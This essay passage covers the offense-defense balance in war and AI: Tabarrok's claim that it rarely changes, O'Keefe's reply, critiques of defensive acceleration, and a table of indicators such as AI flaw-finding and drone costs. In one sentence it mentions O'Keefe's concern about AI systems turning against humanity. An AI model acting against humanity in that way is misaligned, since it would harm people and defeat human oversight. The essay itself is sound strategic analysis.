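Statistical evidence hasn't settled the dispute. In *The Offense-Defense Balance and War Since 1648* (2013), James Fearon calls the support for offense-defense theory "decidedly mixed". In the theory's favor, major powers have not fought one another since they acquired large nuclear arsenals, and states that share a border have fought far more often than states that don't. Nuclear weapons and distance both favor defense, but they could also reduce war for other reasons. For example, distant states have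 less to quarrel about.

### Does the balance ever change much?

In *The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes*, Tabarrok (2023) thinks forecasters expect too much change of any kind. He points out that the share of the world's population killed in war each year shows almost no long-run trend from 1400 to 2013, although armies went from swords to air strikes. Computing has become about ten million times cheaper since the 1970s, yet hackers have not overrun the internet. Reading a human genome has become about a million times cheaper without a noticeable rise in biological attacks.

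His tentative explanation is that every attacker also has to defend. An invader must hold the territory it takes, and hackers must protect their own computers. If a technology makes attack easier for everyone, each side gains as an attacker and loses as a defender, so power may not shift much.

A commenter on the post objects that this explanation doesn't cover someone who wants to cause a pandemic and has nothing to protect. Another notes that little can be learned from past deaths about weapons nobody has yet wanted to use. Only a few governments have ever been able to build the largest possible nuclear weapons, so their restraint is evidence from a small sample.

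O'Keefe replies in *Thoughts on “The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes”* that deaths don't measure the offense-defense balance. The balance describes a particular attacker and defender, and strong defenses can make wars longer and deadlier. France lost about 1.4 million soldiers in the First World War and remained independent, but in 1940 it lost fewer than 100,000 and Germany conquered it. If more deaths meant that attack was easier, attack would seem to have been harder in 1940.

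O'Keefe suggests looking at territory instead. Russia, Canada, China and the United States now control about 30 percent of the world's land, and he is nearly certain that the four most powerful groups of 100,000 years ago controlled far less than 1 percent. But farming, writing and bureaucracy also made large states possible. And the number of independent states has more than doubled since 1945, mostly because empires broke up.

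His more important reply is that even a temporary shift toward offense could do lasting harm. A conquered people gains nothing if defense regains the advantage a century later. O'Keefe is mainly concerned with AI systems that turn against humanity, but his reasoning also applies to a country that leads in AI. Tabarrok's long averages could be accurate and still include a few years in which one actor could defeat everyone else.

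O'Keefe adds that the deadliest wars have become deadlier. In Tabarrok's data, which begin in 1400, no war before 1600 killed more than 100 of every 100,000 people in the world, but several have since. A commenter suggests another explanation, that wars now involve more of the world at once. The English Civil War, for example, killed about 4.5 percent of Britain's population but hardly affected the global rate.

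### A cult of the defensive?

Some critics now see the opposite of the 1914 error in debates about AI, and call it a "cult of the defensive". They object to the hope that societies can stay safe mainly by developing defensive technologies faster than offensive ones. Vitalik Buterin, a cofounder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, calls this approach defensive acceleration.

The critics argue that a technology is rarely defensive in every situation. A missile shield protects cities, but it can also protect a country from retaliation after it strikes first, which is why Van Evera counted the American missile defense program of the 1980s as offensive. Protecting one target can redirect an attacker to another. If a country secured its power grid but not its water supply, an enemy might poison the water. The critics would therefore put more effort into alliances, diplomacy and institutions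 that can spot threats early.

This objection is strong against missile shields but weak against masks or software patches, because masks can't be used to invade a country. Governments can tell many of these cases apart by asking whether a defense would also make it safer for its owner to attack. Masks and patches still help only against the threats they cover, so a government that trusted them too much could repeat France's mistake of 1940 by guarding well against one threat and leaving itself open to another.

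### What forecasters can get right

In *Artificial Intelligence, Foresight, and the Offense-Defense Balance*, Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019) accept that forecasts of the balance often fail, but think some changes are easier to predict than others. They borrow the political scientist Samuel Huntington's distinction between qualitative changes, which introduce a new form of force, and quantitative changes, which expand an existing one. Britain's launch of the dreadnought, a new type of battleship, in 1906 was a qualitative change, and the race between Britain and Germany to build more dreadnoughts was a quantitative one.

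It is hard to predict which side a new form of force will favor because armies have to invent tactics for it, largely by trial and error. When both sides only get more of what they already have, forecasters can work out how the balance shifts as the quantities grow. In one model, more searching for software flaws helps attackers at first and defenders later. Garfinkel and Dafoe think growing drone swarms might follow the same pattern.

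The evidence from 2026 is an imperfect test of the forecast about software. Defenders' patching rose before attacks did, the reverse of what the model would suggest. But developers had given their best AI models to selected defenders first, and most of the attacks used old weaknesses. Reasoning from scaling can help predict what happens when both sides get better tools, but not which side will get them first.

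AI may also create new forms of force, and Garfinkel and Dafoe say its greatest effect might come from one that nobody has foreseen. Still, forecasters sometimes predict a new weapon's effects correctly. In 1946, the American strategist Bernard Brodie wrote that the main purpose of armed forces would now be to avert wars instead of winning them. He didn't need to know the details of future tactics, because one atomic bomb could destroy most of a city. The effects of drones and hacking tools depend much more on those details.

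For these, forecasters can watch for signs that the balance is moving.

| What to watch | Good sign for followers | Good sign for the leader |
|---|---|---|
| Software that AI has already searched many times | Each new search finds fewer serious flaws | Each new model finds many more |
| Older models that search for longer | They find nearly all the flaws that the newest models find | They keep missing the same flaws |
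| The time between a patch and its installation | Most users install it before attackers can exploit the flaw | Attackers exploit the flaw first |
| The cost of stopping an attack drone | It falls below the cost of the drone | It stays far above the cost of the drone |
| Attacks on fronts that drones defend | They gain little ground even when the attacker has much better AI | Attackers clear the drones and advance quickly |
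| Missile submarines on patrol | Searchers keep losing them | Searchers can follow most of them for weeks |

Forecasters can check the second sign without waiting for a war. They can run last year's open-weight model on an old version of a program for 10 or 100 times as long as usual, then compare its results with the flaws that newer models have since found. They would have to use a model trained before anyone published those flaws, because otherwise it might repeat them from its training data. Submarine tracking is much harder for outsiders to judge, because a navy that could follow a rival's submarines would have good reason to keep that secret.
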